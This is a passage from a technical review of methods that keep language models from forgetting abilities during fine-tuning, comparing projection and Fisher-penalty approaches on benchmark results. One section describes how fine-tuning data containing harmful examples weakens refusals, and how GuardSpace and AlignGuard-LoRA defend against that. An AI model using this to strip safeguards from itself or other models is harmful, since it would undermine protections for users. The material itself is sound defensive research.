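To isolate the effect of the projection, Niu and colleagues also trained with ordinary GRPO, with and without its KL penalty. The model trained without the penalty became safe but lost general ability, while the one trained with it kept its abilities but improved much less in safety. NSPO did well on both safety and general ability. This supports projection over no constraint, but the comparison with the KL penalty depends on the penalty's strength, which Niu and colleagues give as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. They do not show results for a range of values.

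Projection increased the time per training step by 5% on Llama and 8% on Qwen, compared with 34% and 37% for the KL penalty.

### Does NSPO guarantee preservation?

Niu and colleagues say they prove that NSPO preserves the model's core capabilities. Their proof is the single-layer argument given earlier, which requires updates to be exactly orthogonal to the recorded inputs, but the updates in the actual runs are not exactly orthogonal.

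Niu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use an eigenvalue cut-off instead. If the eigenvalues are averages over tokens, a weight change of length 10 along a direction just below the cut-off typically changes the output by about 0.22. Their formula, however, sums over tokens. If their code also sums, doubling the reference text roughly doubles every eigenvalue, so the same cut-off becomes stricter.

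The proof also assumes that training subtracts the projected gradient itself, which Adam would not do. The runs departed from the proof by using weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, even along protected directions. At the settings used, it removes only about one part in 100 million per step, so it is harmless in practice.

Even if the guarantee held exactly, it would cover only the 1,000 recorded examples, not mathematics or coding in general. The evidence that capabilities survive therefore comes from the benchmarks. One of these, GSM8K, is also the source of the mathematics examples, but this overlap does not seem to explain the result. Qwen scored 83.2% on GSM8K with a projector computed from code alone and 82.9% with one computed from mathematics.

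The choice of cut-off made little difference either. Raising it a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, changed the GSM8K score from 82.2% to 82.0% and the MATH score from 74.7% to 75.1%. These scores show no clear pattern, although Niu and colleagues recommend a moderate cut-off as the best compromise. Perhaps unconstrained training does most of its damage along the inputs' leading directions, which every version of the projector blocks. If so, a rough projector is enough, without the near-exact preservation in the proof.

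### Keeping refusals through ordinary fine-tuning

Developers may also want to protect safety behaviour while teaching the model something else. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The model's rate of harmful replies rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, the rate rose to 56%.

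Their method, GuardSpace, uses harmful prompts as the retain set, because these are the inputs that trigger refusals. It records each layer's inputs on 520 such prompts and computes a projector P onto their null space. LoRA's trainable correction is a product BA of two thin matrices. GuardSpace changes the layer to

(W′ + BAP)x,

where W′ is frozen. For a recorded harmful input, Px = 0, so the correction has no effect whatever values A and B take. Adam cannot undo this protection as it can with gradient projection, because P is part of the layer itself.

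GuardSpace also changes how the adapters are initialised. It multiplies the original matrix W by the second-moment matrix of the harmful inputs, which emphasises the parts of W that those inputs use most. It then decomposes the result into components ranked by size, freezes the large ones and builds the initial A and B from the 128 smallest. Setting W′ = W − BAP keeps the model's outputs unchanged before training.

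The table shows results after fine-tuning on GSM8K:

| Model | Harmful training examples | Harmful replies, LoRA | Harmful replies, GuardSpace | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 8.8% | 2.8% | 24.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 56.0% | 3.6% | 23.8% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 60.0% | 2.4% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 10% | 30.0% | 3.2% | 66.4% | 65.4% |
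| Gemma-2-9B | 10% | 50.0% | 2.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

Zhang and colleagues' main results use data with 10% harmful examples, where GuardSpace has a large advantage. In that setting, 14.4% of Llama's replies were still harmful with the best earlier defence. With clean data, the same defence reduced this to 2.4%, slightly lower than GuardSpace, but its accuracy was 2.8 points lower. On Gemma, adding safety examples to the training data, a form of replay, matched GuardSpace's harmful reply rate of 2.8% and reached 76.2% accuracy, six points higher than GuardSpace.

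In an ablation on Llama with 10% harmful data, nearly all the protection came from the projector. Removing it raised the rate of harmful replies from 3.6% to 52.0%, whereas removing the special starting point raised the rate only to 5.2%. When the projector had only 120 prompts, the rate was 24.8%, but it levelled off at 4% to 6% from about 220 prompts upwards. So few examples may be enough because refusing harmful requests is a narrow behaviour compared with general ability.

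The accuracy comparison is less fair because the LoRA baseline used adapters of rank 8, while GuardSpace started from 128 components. GuardSpace's adapters therefore had far more trainable weights, which could explain some of its gains in mathematics.

The guarantee is also weaker than the formula suggests. Zhang and colleagues define P using eigenvalues of exactly zero, but even at ten tokens each, 520 prompts supply 5,200 input vectors, more than the 4,096 inputs of most layers in Llama-2-7B. The exact null space may well be empty, in which case the program must treat eigenvalues below some cut-off as zero. Even an exact projector would protect only the processing of the recorded prompts, and therefore only the first token of each reply. Later tokens create new inputs that the projector may not cover. Still, the low rates on unseen prompts indicate that the protection generalises, at least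 to requests similar to the recorded ones.

### Choosing a Fisher matrix for safety

A Fisher penalty could protect refusals without a cut-off. In *AlignGuard-LoRA*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) combine such a penalty with a projection. They split each LoRA update into an "alignment-critical" part, along the directions in which the Fisher matrix is largest, and a remainder for the new task. A Fisher-weighted penalty restrains the first part and a separate penalty stabilises the second. Further terms penalise overlap between the weights that the two parts change.

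The weak point is that Das and colleagues compute the Fisher matrix from the new task's loss, so its largest directions are those that matter most to the new task. In the two-weight example, the new task's input is (1, 0), so the matrix's only nonzero entry is for θ₁. The penalty would restrain the one weight that the new task needs to change, and could protect the old task only by reducing learning on the new task.

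Das and colleagues support their choice with a test in which even small updates along the large directions made the model refuse fewer unsafe prompts. This suggests that the task's sensitive directions overlap with those for safety, but it does not show that they are the best directions to protect. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues instead compute the Fisher matrix on alignment data. To second order, the damage from a weight change Δ is then ½ΔᵀFΔ, as in the KL derivation of EWC with safety examples as the retain set. Capping this damage at a tolerance ε confines the weights to an ellipsoid around θ₀.

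Das and colleagues report that AlignGuard-LoRA reduces the loss of safety behaviour by up to 50% compared with standard fine-tuning, while keeping similar task performance. They tested it on Llama 3 with DriftCheck, their own set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. Their main ablation measures task accuracy as they add each component, so it does not show how much of the safety benefit comes from the Fisher penalty.

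They also claim that the method reduces forgetting of the pre-training data, based partly on a power law fitting the losses better. On scientific papers, for example, the relative error of the fit fell from 0.48 to 0.31. But a smaller fitting error means only that the losses follow the curve more closely, and a model whose losses do so could still forget a great deal.

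## Trials in fact editing and skill fine-tuning

Correcting a fact should change only a few answers, so nearly all of a model's behaviour belongs in the retain set. Ikram and colleagues tested CrispEdit, their projection method based on K-FAC, by making 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The edits came from ZsRE, a set of factual questions with the answers the model should learn. For example, one question asks for the status of the Cebu flowerpecker, a bird, and the new answer is "endangered species".

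Each edited model generated its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they matched the targets. The models received every question twice, once after an instruction to answer it and once on its own. Ikram and colleagues measured the damage from editing with MMLU for knowledge, IFEval for instruction following and GSM8K for written solutions to school mathematics problems. All scores are percentages.

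| Method | Edits, with request | Edits, question alone | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Plain, one layer only | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 | 1.9 | 69.2 | 29.6 | 39.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

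CrispEdit made the most successful edits and did little or no measurable harm. Its apparent gain of 2.5 points on GSM8K is noise, since it amounts to only five of the 200 questions tested. The plain run in the second row used CrispEdit's set-up without the projector, so the difference between the two runs is good evidence that the projection works.

The one-layer run is LocBF-FT, an existing method that fine-tunes a single, carefully chosen layer. It preserved the three abilities as well as CrispEdit did, without any projection. CrispEdit was better only at the edits themselves, and its advantage grew with the number of edits. After 10,000 edits, CrispEdit still answered 77.4% of the questions correctly with the request, compared with 53.5% for LocBF-FT.

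### Damage that MMLU missed

Plain fine-tuning and Adam-NSCL left MMLU within 0.3 points of its original value, while IFEval fell by 24 and 40 points, respectively. When Ikram and colleagues made the plain edits in sequence instead of all together, MMLU was still 68.8%, but IFEval fell to 19.4% and GSM8K to 6.5%. Testing only on MMLU would have missed the losses in all three models.

As in the trials by Shi and colleagues, the damage showed up in written replies, which MMLU does not test. Both the plain model and the Adam-NSCL model had learned the new facts but could no longer state them without repeating themselves. When asked about the flowerpecker, both repeated "endangered species" over and over. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to mark repeated answers wrong, so the repetition also lowered the editing scores.

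The damage did show up on at least one multiple-choice test. After plain fine-tuning, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 58.0% to 43.0%. The harm from AlphaEdit was different because it also lowered the MMLU score by 17 points.

### When projection did worse than nothing

Adam-NSCL, which projects updates away from the retained inputs of each layer, scored below plain fine-tuning on IFEval and GSM8K. Ikram and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of facts, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit, and with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Adam-NSCL had the lower GSM8K score in all six combinations of model and fact set, although the gap was under four points in three of them. With the smaller model, it scored higher than plain fine-tuning on IFEval.

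One possible cause is the overlap problem described earlier, which forces the weights to move further along directions that are only approximately free. Adam-NSCL may also have trained for longer. It took 29 minutes on ZsRE, compared with under five for plain fine-tuning. The projection is unlikely to explain the extra time, because CrispEdit also projects every gradient and took four minutes.

### How far to trust the comparison

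Ikram and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, with settings from EasyEdit, a public toolkit. The methods' developers had tuned these settings for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, so the main table is a fairer comparison than many. Even so, two established editors, MEMIT and MEND, scored almost zero on both the edits and GSM8K, which suggests that their settings did not suit thousands of edits. On the smaller Qwen model, AlphaEdit's MMLU score fell to 25%, the same as guessing. An eigenvalue cut-off chosen for a different model could easily cause this drop.

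Ikram and colleagues set CrispEdit's threshold γ, the share of the curvature it blocks, to 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for the other two datasets. They got the highest editing score in their ablation at 0.7. At γ = 0.9, CrispEdit got 71.2% of the ZsRE edits right with the request and 48.0% without it, compared with 70.1% and 48.1% for AlphaEdit. CrispEdit's lead in editing on ZsRE therefore depends on the threshold, but it kept its lead in preservation at both settings, with IFEval and GSM8K scores close to the original model's.

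The original AlphaEdit tests used an easier measure called teacher forcing. At each step, the model sees the correct answer up to that point and has to predict only the next token. It cannot ramble, because the target also fixes the length, and an early mistake cannot derail the rest of the answer. Ikram and colleagues scored every method this way too:

| Method | ZsRE edits, teacher forcing | ZsRE edits, free writing with request |
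|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.1 | 46.8 |
| Adam-NSCL | 98.8 | 16.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.7 | 70.1 |
| CrispEdit | 99.1 | 80.5 |

AlphaEdit scores lower than plain fine-tuning under teacher forcing, but higher when the model generates text freely. The stricter free-generation test therefore helped AlphaEdit relative to most of the other methods. It doesn't explain AlphaEdit's low capability scores, which come from separate benchmarks.

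AlphaEdit did better than CrispEdit in some comparisons. When the prompt contained only the question, AlphaEdit got 73.9% of the WikiBigEdit edits right, compared with 28.4% for CrispEdit. On CounterFact, its score for leaving other facts unchanged was 69.1%, compared with 55.2% for CrispEdit and 89.4% for the unedited model. A method can preserve mathematics and instruction following while disturbing facts close to the ones it edits.

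CrispEdit did less well on Qwen2.5-1.5B. After the ZsRE edits, IFEval fell from 48.3% to 32.8% and ARC-Challenge from 52.0% to 42.0%, so the paper's headline figure of less than 1% average degradation does not hold for that model. LocBF-FT kept IFEval at 42.0% and made more successful edits than CrispEdit on WikiBigEdit.

### Thresholds and a retain set of 100 samples

On ZsRE, Ikram and colleagues varied γ from 0.5 to 0.99, and the three capability scores hardly changed. The share of edits that succeeded fell to 37.8% at γ = 0.99, the strictest setting.

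They call the method reasonably robust to this threshold, but CounterFact is an exception. At γ = 0.5, IFEval fell to 50.4% and GSM8K to 43.5%. Edit success also fell, from 79.4% at γ = 0.9 to 45.5%, even though the looser constraint gave training more room. This was presumably because the model was losing its ability to write a clean answer.

The retain set consisted of Wikipedia samples, and it could be very small. These are the results on ZsRE at γ = 0.9:

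| Retained samples | Edits, with request | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 68.3 | 74.0 |
| 100 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 75.0 |
| 10,000 | 71.2 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 72.0 |

A hundred samples were enough to estimate the projector, and fifty were nearly enough. A hundred samples can supply thousands of input vectors, and the projector only has to capture the directions with the most curvature. Estimating rare directions would take more text, but at γ = 0.9 the projector leaves many of them unblocked anyway.

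More surprisingly, a model edited by CrispEdit with Wikipedia text still scored 71.0% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, after 10,000 edits. In the trials by Kwon and colleagues, AlphaEdit with a Wikipedia retain set lost most of its GSM8K score after 20,000 edits. The models and the numbers of edits differ, so this doesn't show that curvature constraints are less sensitive to the choice of text, but that would be worth testing.

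The sequential version of CrispEdit, which handles 100 edits at a time, is closer to AlphaEdit because both apply edits in rounds. It got 71.1% of the ZsRE edits right with the request and 72.8% without, and took 44 minutes, compared with seven hours for AlphaEdit. When Ikram and colleagues left the question's tokens out of the curvature estimate for past edits, success with the request fell to 12%, even with larger rounds that contained more tokens. They do not know why, but suspect the cause is K-FAC's assumption that tokens are independent.

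### LoRA-Null

Adapters offer a cheaper way to keep updates in a null space, because training changes only two thin matrices per layer. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Null*, choose the starting values of those matrices so that they ignore the retained inputs. The procedure for each layer is:

1. Run 256 questions from NQ Open, a factual question set, through the model and record the layer's inputs.
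2. Find the directions in which those inputs are smallest, as many as the adapter's rank, and make them the columns of U.
3. Compute WUUᵀ, the part of the original matrix W that reads from those directions, and factor it into the starting values of B and A.
4. Replace W with W − BA, so that the model's outputs are unchanged before training.

In the first version, training then updates both A and B, so Ax can grow for the retained inputs x. The second version freezes A, so Ax stays close to zero for every recorded input x, and BAx stays small unless B grows large.

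Tang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics and measured its factual recall on TriviaQA and NQ Open. All the adapters in this table have the same number of trainable weights:

| Method | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5 | 18.8 | – |
| LoRA | 46.0 | 1.2 | 43.0 |
| LoRA with A random and frozen | 45.5 | 3.4 | 35.9 |
| LoRA-Null, both trained | 50.0 | 8.0 | 44.4 |
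| LoRA-Null, A frozen | 51.2 | 9.7 | 45.0 |

Freezing a random A, the control in the third row, barely helped, so the benefit of the frozen version comes from A's direction. The model still lost half its NQ Open score, even though the retain set came from NQ Open.

Some of this loss may come from changes in wording, since the tests require an exact match with the expected answer. On LLaMA-3-8B, ordinary LoRA training on general instructions raised the score on a third factual test, WebQS, from 13.7% to 20.5%. The model probably didn't learn that many new facts from instructions, so the score must depend partly on how it phrases its answers.

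LoRA-Null's advantage was also less consistent on the newer model. After training on code, LLaMA-3-8B scored 12.7% on NQ Open with the first version of LoRA-Null and 15.9% with the random frozen A. But the random version learned less code, scoring 40.6% on the HumanEval coding test compared with 48.8% for LoRA-Null.

### Null-Basis LoRA

Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, build the constraint into the adapter and still train both of its factors. Their update is

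ΔW = BCNᵀ,

where the columns of N are the low-energy directions of the retained inputs. N stays fixed, so Adam cannot undo the protection, as with GuardSpace. LoRA-Null's frozen version limits the adapter to as many input directions as its rank and fixes them in advance. Here C can choose any combination from the whole approximate null space.

The trials used two Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems step by step. The retain set consisted of the models' own worked solutions to 512 problems. The researchers protected the leading directions that held 99% of the inputs' squared length, then trained a separate adapter for each of nine tasks: eight sets of common-sense or science questions and one on calling software tools. The table shows averages over the nine runs. MiLoRA starts its adapter from the smallest singular directions of the weights.

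| Method | 3B, new task | 3B, mathematics | 1.5B, new task | 1.5B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 63.8 | – | 80.1 |
| LoRA | 84.7 | 13.9 | 79.8 | 16.7 |
| MiLoRA | 82.6 | 15.8 | 72.4 | 50.9 |
| LoRA-Null | 83.6 | 55.0 | 74.2 | 60.0 |
| Replay | 84.5 | 60.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| Adam-NSCL | 83.9 | 63.3 | 72.1 | 78.8 |
| Null-Basis LoRA | 84.6 | 63.2 | 79.2 | 80.0 |

Models trained with Null-Basis LoRA learned the new tasks about as well as those trained with LoRA and lost almost none of their mathematical ability. For the smaller model, the method's lead on the new tasks comes entirely from tool use, where several other methods scored near zero on a test of only 62 examples. On the other eight tasks, every method in the table averaged between 80% and 82%.

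The collapse under ordinary LoRA was largely a change in how the model answered questions. The common-sense training answers were only a few words long, and after training on them, the 3B model answered a question about asymptotes with "the correct answer is" and a wrong number, without showing any working. When the new task was tool use, whose answers have a different form, the same model still scored 58.2% on mathematics. The projector may mostly have preserved the model's tendency to reason before answering here.

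Adam-NSCL preserved mathematics nearly as well as Null-Basis LoRA, in sharp contrast to its results in fact editing. The retained inputs in this study came from the model's own solutions to problems like those in the test, so they matched the ability being preserved unusually well. However, Adam-NSCL trains every weight and projects at every step, so on the 3B model it took 6.3 times as long and needed 2.1 times the peak memory.

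Null-Basis LoRA also protected performance beyond the benchmark that supplied the retain set. Across five mathematics and science tests, including that benchmark, the 3B model averaged 67.7% before fine-tuning and 67.1% after. As with CrispEdit, a small retain set was enough. Results were stable with 64 examples, but with 32, the mathematics score fell to 49.2% after fine-tuning on one task.

Fang, Tzou and colleagues also checked how quickly successive rounds of training shrink the approximate null space. They trained the 3B model on the eight question sets together, merged the adapter into the weights, recomputed N to cover both the old and new abilities, and then trained on tool use. The mathematics score stayed at 64% throughout, common-sense accuracy was still 85% after the second stage, and tool use reached 74%. After both stages, the approximate null space still contained 25.0% of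 the input directions in the attention layers, 23.0% in the feed-forward blocks' first matrices and 33.4% in their second matrices.

These shares depend on the 99% rule, and a stricter rule would leave fewer free directions. The constraint is approximate, as in NSPO and GuardSpace, although the paper calls it exact. Two rounds of training are too few to tell whether there would be enough free directions for ten.

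### Large weights or active inputs

All the methods so far in this section use retained examples to decide which directions to protect. Another group uses only the weights and protects the leading singular directions, which are the pairs of input and output directions with the largest singular values (amplification factors), on the theory that the model's most important knowledge is stored there.

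Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, put a projector on each side of the adapter, so that the update ignores the top k input directions and adds nothing along the top k output directions. They prove that training then leaves the top k pairs of directions and their singular values exactly unchanged. The proof applies to inputs along those k directions, which may not be the ones the matrix receives when the model uses a given ability.

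If a layer has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and OPLoRA protects its largest direction, (1, 0), training can change only the bottom-right entry. Raising that entry from 1 to 2 leaves the output for the input (1, 0) at (3, 0). But if the retained ability uses the input (0, 1), its output doubles from (0, 1) to (0, 2). A projector based on that input would instead fix the second column and leave the first free to change, including the large entry, 3. Changing the first column would harm any ability that uses (1, 0) and is missing from the retain set.

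Xiong and Xie compared OPLoRA with other LoRA variants, including LoRA-Null, on LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They report that OPLoRA forgot less while learning new tasks competitively. Chavan and colleagues' experiment with Adam also favours this approach, though part of the benefit there may have come from smaller steps.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a penalty instead of a projector. With the top k output and input directions as the columns of U and V, it adds

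λ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

to the loss, which is the squared size of the change between those two sets of directions. The justification is that large singular directions are a cheap stand-in for the directions with high Fisher information. In the first attention layer of three models, a block containing 5% of the possible direction pairs held about 20% of the gradients' squared length. That is four times its share by chance, so the overlap is real, but the other 80% of the gradient lies outside the block.

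The penalty brought small gains on Qwen2.5-7B. After training on mathematics, the model's average on six other benchmarks fell from 54.1 to 52.7 with plain fine-tuning and to 53.4 with the penalty. Its mathematics average was 37.8 with plain fine-tuning and 39.2 with the penalty. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain fine-tuning raised the average on the other benchmarks, so there was no average loss for the penalty to prevent. A competing method that reweights the training tokens kept Qwen's average on the other benchmarks slightly higher, at 53.7, but improved mathematics less. The penalty added only 6% to the computing time.

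*Fora* makes the case against protecting the large directions, with an experiment that changes only the source of the input projector. Its method trains a full matrix between two projectors. The output projector always blocks the 100 largest output directions of the weights. The input projector blocks either the 100 largest input directions of the weights or the 16 directions in which the retained ability's inputs are largest. The researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B on the ability to be kept, then on a new task, and averaged the results over five runs:

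| Kept ability and new task | Before | No protection | Weight directions | Input directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation kept, sentence parsing learned (perplexity, lower is better) | 4.35 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.39 |
| Translation kept, mathematics learned (perplexity, lower is better) | 4.35 | 4.40 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| Mathematics kept, translation learned (accuracy, higher is better) | 49.7% | 47.4% | 47.1% | 48.8% |

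Protecting 16 input directions prevented most of the damage, while protecting the weights' directions was no better than protecting nothing. Protecting the input directions only slightly reduced performance on the new tasks, with parsing accuracy at 98.6%, compared with 99.0% without protection. The full Fora method adds a small adjustable term for the protected directions, which made almost no difference.

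The same study tested OPLoRA on the parsing task. Translation perplexity was 4.54, the same as with ordinary LoRA, compared with 4.38 for Fora's low-rank version. CorDA, which uses the retained inputs only to choose the adapter's starting point, also reached 4.38, so identifying the right directions mattered more in this trial than enforcing them.

The Null-Basis LoRA trials also favor choosing directions from the inputs rather than the weights, but unlike the Fora trials, they suggest that a good starting point is not enough. On the 3B model, starting from the weights' smallest directions (MiLoRA) preserved hardly more mathematical ability than ordinary LoRA, while starting from the inputs' smallest directions (LoRA-Null) preserved most of it. Enforcing the constraint throughout training preserved nearly all the rest. The two sets of trials may differ because the damage was much greater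 in the Null-Basis LoRA trials.

In *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme*, the published version of the LoRA-Null work, Tang, Hu and colleagues offer a reason for the difference. They find that a layer's inputs occupy far fewer effective dimensions than its weights, so the inputs' null space holds less of the model's knowledge. The inputs also reflect the text and all the earlier layers, whereas a weight matrix contains information about only one layer.

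The evidence favours protecting input directions over the weights' directions when a developer can collect examples of the ability to be kept, though much of it comes from researchers testing their own method against rivals. The main contrary result is OPLoRA's reported advantage over LoRA-Null. Protecting the weights' directions needs no retain set, which is useful when nobody knows which abilities are at risk.

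*Fora*'s claim that each ability has its own directions is less certain. Varying the number of protected input directions from 4 to 64 changed the retained mathematics score by at most 0.4 points. If four directions are enough, they may be ones that almost any text uses, such as the layer's average input. That would also help explain how a hundred Wikipedia samples could protect mathematics in CrispEdit. One could distinguish the two explanations by building the projector from unrelated text and measuring how much of the benefit remains.

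## Trials of Fisher penalties in fine-tuning and unlearning

Most of the language-model trials described so far used the diagonal Fisher penalty as a baseline for a new method. In their 2026 translation study, Scholz and colleagues instead compared eleven existing ways of reducing forgetting and did not propose one of their own.

They first trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to translate into English from Amharic, Arabic or Spanish, using about a million sentence pairs. This stage took 95 runs because they tried several settings of most methods. They then slightly retuned the best settings for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained it to translate both ways between English and either Spanish or Arabic. For EWC, they estimated the Fisher values on Tülu 3, a public collection of general instructions with answers.

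The table shows the first stage. The translation score is COMET, which uses a trained model to compare each translation with a reference. The general score averages eight benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and IFEval. EWC-DR is the variant that reverses the logits when computing importance values.

| Training | Amharic, translation | Amharic, general | Arabic, translation | Arabic, general | Spanish, translation | Spanish, general |
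|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.6 | 44.9 | 75.8 | 44.9 | 81.3 | 44.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.5 | 38.6 | 84.3 | 36.8 | 86.2 | 37.9 |
| EWC | 70.9 | 42.4 | 83.3 | 44.0 | 85.9 | 44.2 |
| EWC-DR | 71.3 | 38.6 | 80.9 | 44.1 | 85.0 | 44.7 |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) prevented about 90% of the loss of general ability for Arabic and Spanish, and 60% for Amharic, where the model had far more to learn. For almost every setting of the other methods, at least one EWC setting scored higher on both translation and general ability.

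EWC-DR preserved slightly more general ability than EWC for Arabic and Spanish but led to worse translations, and for Amharic it did not protect general ability. Scholz and colleagues chose settings by adding the general-ability and translation scores. EWC had the higher total in all three languages, though by only 0.4 points in Spanish, and they dropped EWC-DR from the second stage. EWC-DR's large gains in image classification did not carry over. One likely reason is that a language model's Fisher values are less prone to vanish.

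### General ability kept, control of translations lost

The second stage also tested three kinds of instruction that modify a translation. The formality test asks for formal or informal wording, such as *usted* or *tú* for "you". The gender test asks for the opposite grammatical gender from the one the source suggests. The length test asks for a shorter or longer translation and checks whether the request changed the length. These are the results for Spanish:

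| Training | Translation | General | Formality | Gender | Length | Average of the three controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 86.6 | 51.5 | 75.3 | 71.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 | 17.8 | 22.9 | 32.3 |
| EWC | 87.0 | 65.1 | 55.5 | 18.2 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| Selective projection decay | 86.8 | 60.2 | 72.0 | 38.5 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Data mixing with control examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 95.1 | 78.4 | 27.5 | 67.0 |

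With EWC, the model learned to translate as well as with plain fine-tuning and lost only 1.7 points of general ability instead of 11.0. But it almost completely lost the ability to control the formality of its translations, scoring 55.5%. A model that ignores the formality request scores about 50%, because it gives the same translation both times, which is right for one request and wrong for the other.

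EWC's three-point lead on the average comes entirely from length, and even that gain is doubtful. When the prompt asked for a longer translation, the EWC model wrote more text, but much of it was wrong, and its translation score fell to 74.3, compared with 83.7 after plain fine-tuning.

The general benchmarks showed little sign of this. The EWC model still scored 72.1% on IFEval, down from 78.7%, so it could follow instructions in general while ignoring those about translation. Similarly, the Arabic run had a general score of 66.1 but averaged 32.7 on the gender and length controls. The original model had scored 66.8 on both.

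### Why better-targeted Fisher values did not help

Scholz and colleagues tested whether the Fisher values computed on Tülu 3 missed the weights that matter for controlled translation, since Tülu 3 may contain little of it. In the Spanish run, they instead computed the values on 1,600 examples of formality and gender control. The control average was 34.8, no better than before, and the general score fell to 58.1. With a mixture of general and control examples, the control average was 35.0 and the general score was 63.3.

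They also compared how the importance was spread over the network's layers. The profiles were nearly identical for all three sources, with most of the importance in the first six layers and the last one. They acknowledge that individual weights within a layer could still differ.

They attribute this to a difference in how strongly training pushes the two kinds of ability to change. Translation training apparently pushes only weakly on the weights behind the general benchmarks, so a moderate penalty can hold them. The controls operate on translation prompts, so the weights behind them receive strong gradients throughout training. This would matter under the earlier EWC formula, in which a weight moves a fraction h/(h + λFᵢ) of the way to its new optimum, where h is the curvature of the new loss. At the same penalty strength, λFᵢ = 1, a weight with h = 0.1 moves 9% of the way and a weight with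 h = 10 moves 91%.

Scholz and colleagues did not measure how far individual weights moved, and they call the explanation a hypothesis. A stronger penalty would be a natural test. All the EWC runs they report on the 8B model used λ = 1,000, and in Spanish all three translated exactly as well as plain fine-tuning, so they could probably have raised λ somewhat without hurting translation. Changing the source of the Fisher values can also change their scale, and therefore the strength of the penalty. Better-targeted data was thus not enough at this setting, but it is still unclear whether a diagonal penalty could protect the controls at a higher λ.

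### What data mixing taught

Data mixing came much closer to the original control scores. Scholz and colleagues added 800 general examples and the 1,600 control examples to the million translation examples. Formality and gender scores then rose above the original model's, which suggests that the model learned these skills anew from the examples. Length control, which the added examples did not cover, stayed almost as poor as with plain fine-tuning.

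The skills also depended on the wording of the prompts. The training and test prompts both asked for a translation "maintaining a formal tone" or the informal equivalent. When the researchers reworded the training prompts but not the test prompts, for example to ask for the formal "form of address", the control average dropped from 67.0 to 33.7. A developer who tested only with the training prompts would have concluded that the model still followed instructions about formality.

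Selective projection decay kept more of the controls than any other method that used no control examples. It pulls a weight matrix back towards its original values only when the gradient suggests that the update is moving in a harmful direction. It may have worked better because it doesn't rely on fixed importance values, which can be wrong, but the study doesn't isolate the cause.

Large-scale replay, which mixed in the whole general collection, took 53.5 hours, compared with 16.9 for plain fine-tuning on the same hardware. It also preserved less general ability in Spanish than EWC did (60.0 against 65.1).

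### Eight kinds of text and three penalty strengths

In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) show more clearly what λ does. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on eight kinds of text in turn, including medical abstracts, financial text and fiction. They used LoRA on the attention layers' output matrices and estimated the diagonal Fisher from 64 sequences after training on each kind of text.

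The table gives changes in perplexity relative to the original model, so negative numbers are improvements. The first column is the average change across the kinds of text, each measured just after the model trained on it. The second is the average change across the seven earlier kinds, measured at the end of the sequence.

| Method | Just after training | Earlier texts at the end |
|---|---|---|
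| LoRA | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| LoRA with EWC, λ = 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| LoRA with EWC, λ = 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| LoRA with EWC, λ = 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |
| LoRA with replay | −22.4% | −13.7% |
| GAIN-FFN | −17.3% | −13.4% |

The weakest penalty removed more than two thirds of the final damage and barely reduced learning. Stronger penalties reduced learning substantially. At λ = 10,000, the model still ended up better on the earlier texts than the original model, even though it had lost about three quarters of what it gained on them. At λ = 100,000, it kept most of its gains, but they were much smaller to begin with.

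Replay did better on both measures than either of the two stronger penalties, and it needed only 16 stored sequences for each earlier kind of text.

Yao and colleagues' own method, GAIN-FFN, multiplies existing features by learned factors instead of adding a correction to the weights. It beats the strongest penalty on both measures, but EWC was tested at only three values of λ, spaced ten times apart, and its best compromise may lie between them. Their explanation for GAIN-FFN's success is also weak. They argue that LoRA forgets because it adds output directions outside those the original matrix can produce. But GPT-2 Large's attention output matrices are square (1,280 by 1,280). If such a matrix has full rank, as trained matrices usually do, it can already produce every output direction, so LoRA cannot add any. GAIN-FFN may do less damage simply because it can change the model in far fewer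 ways.

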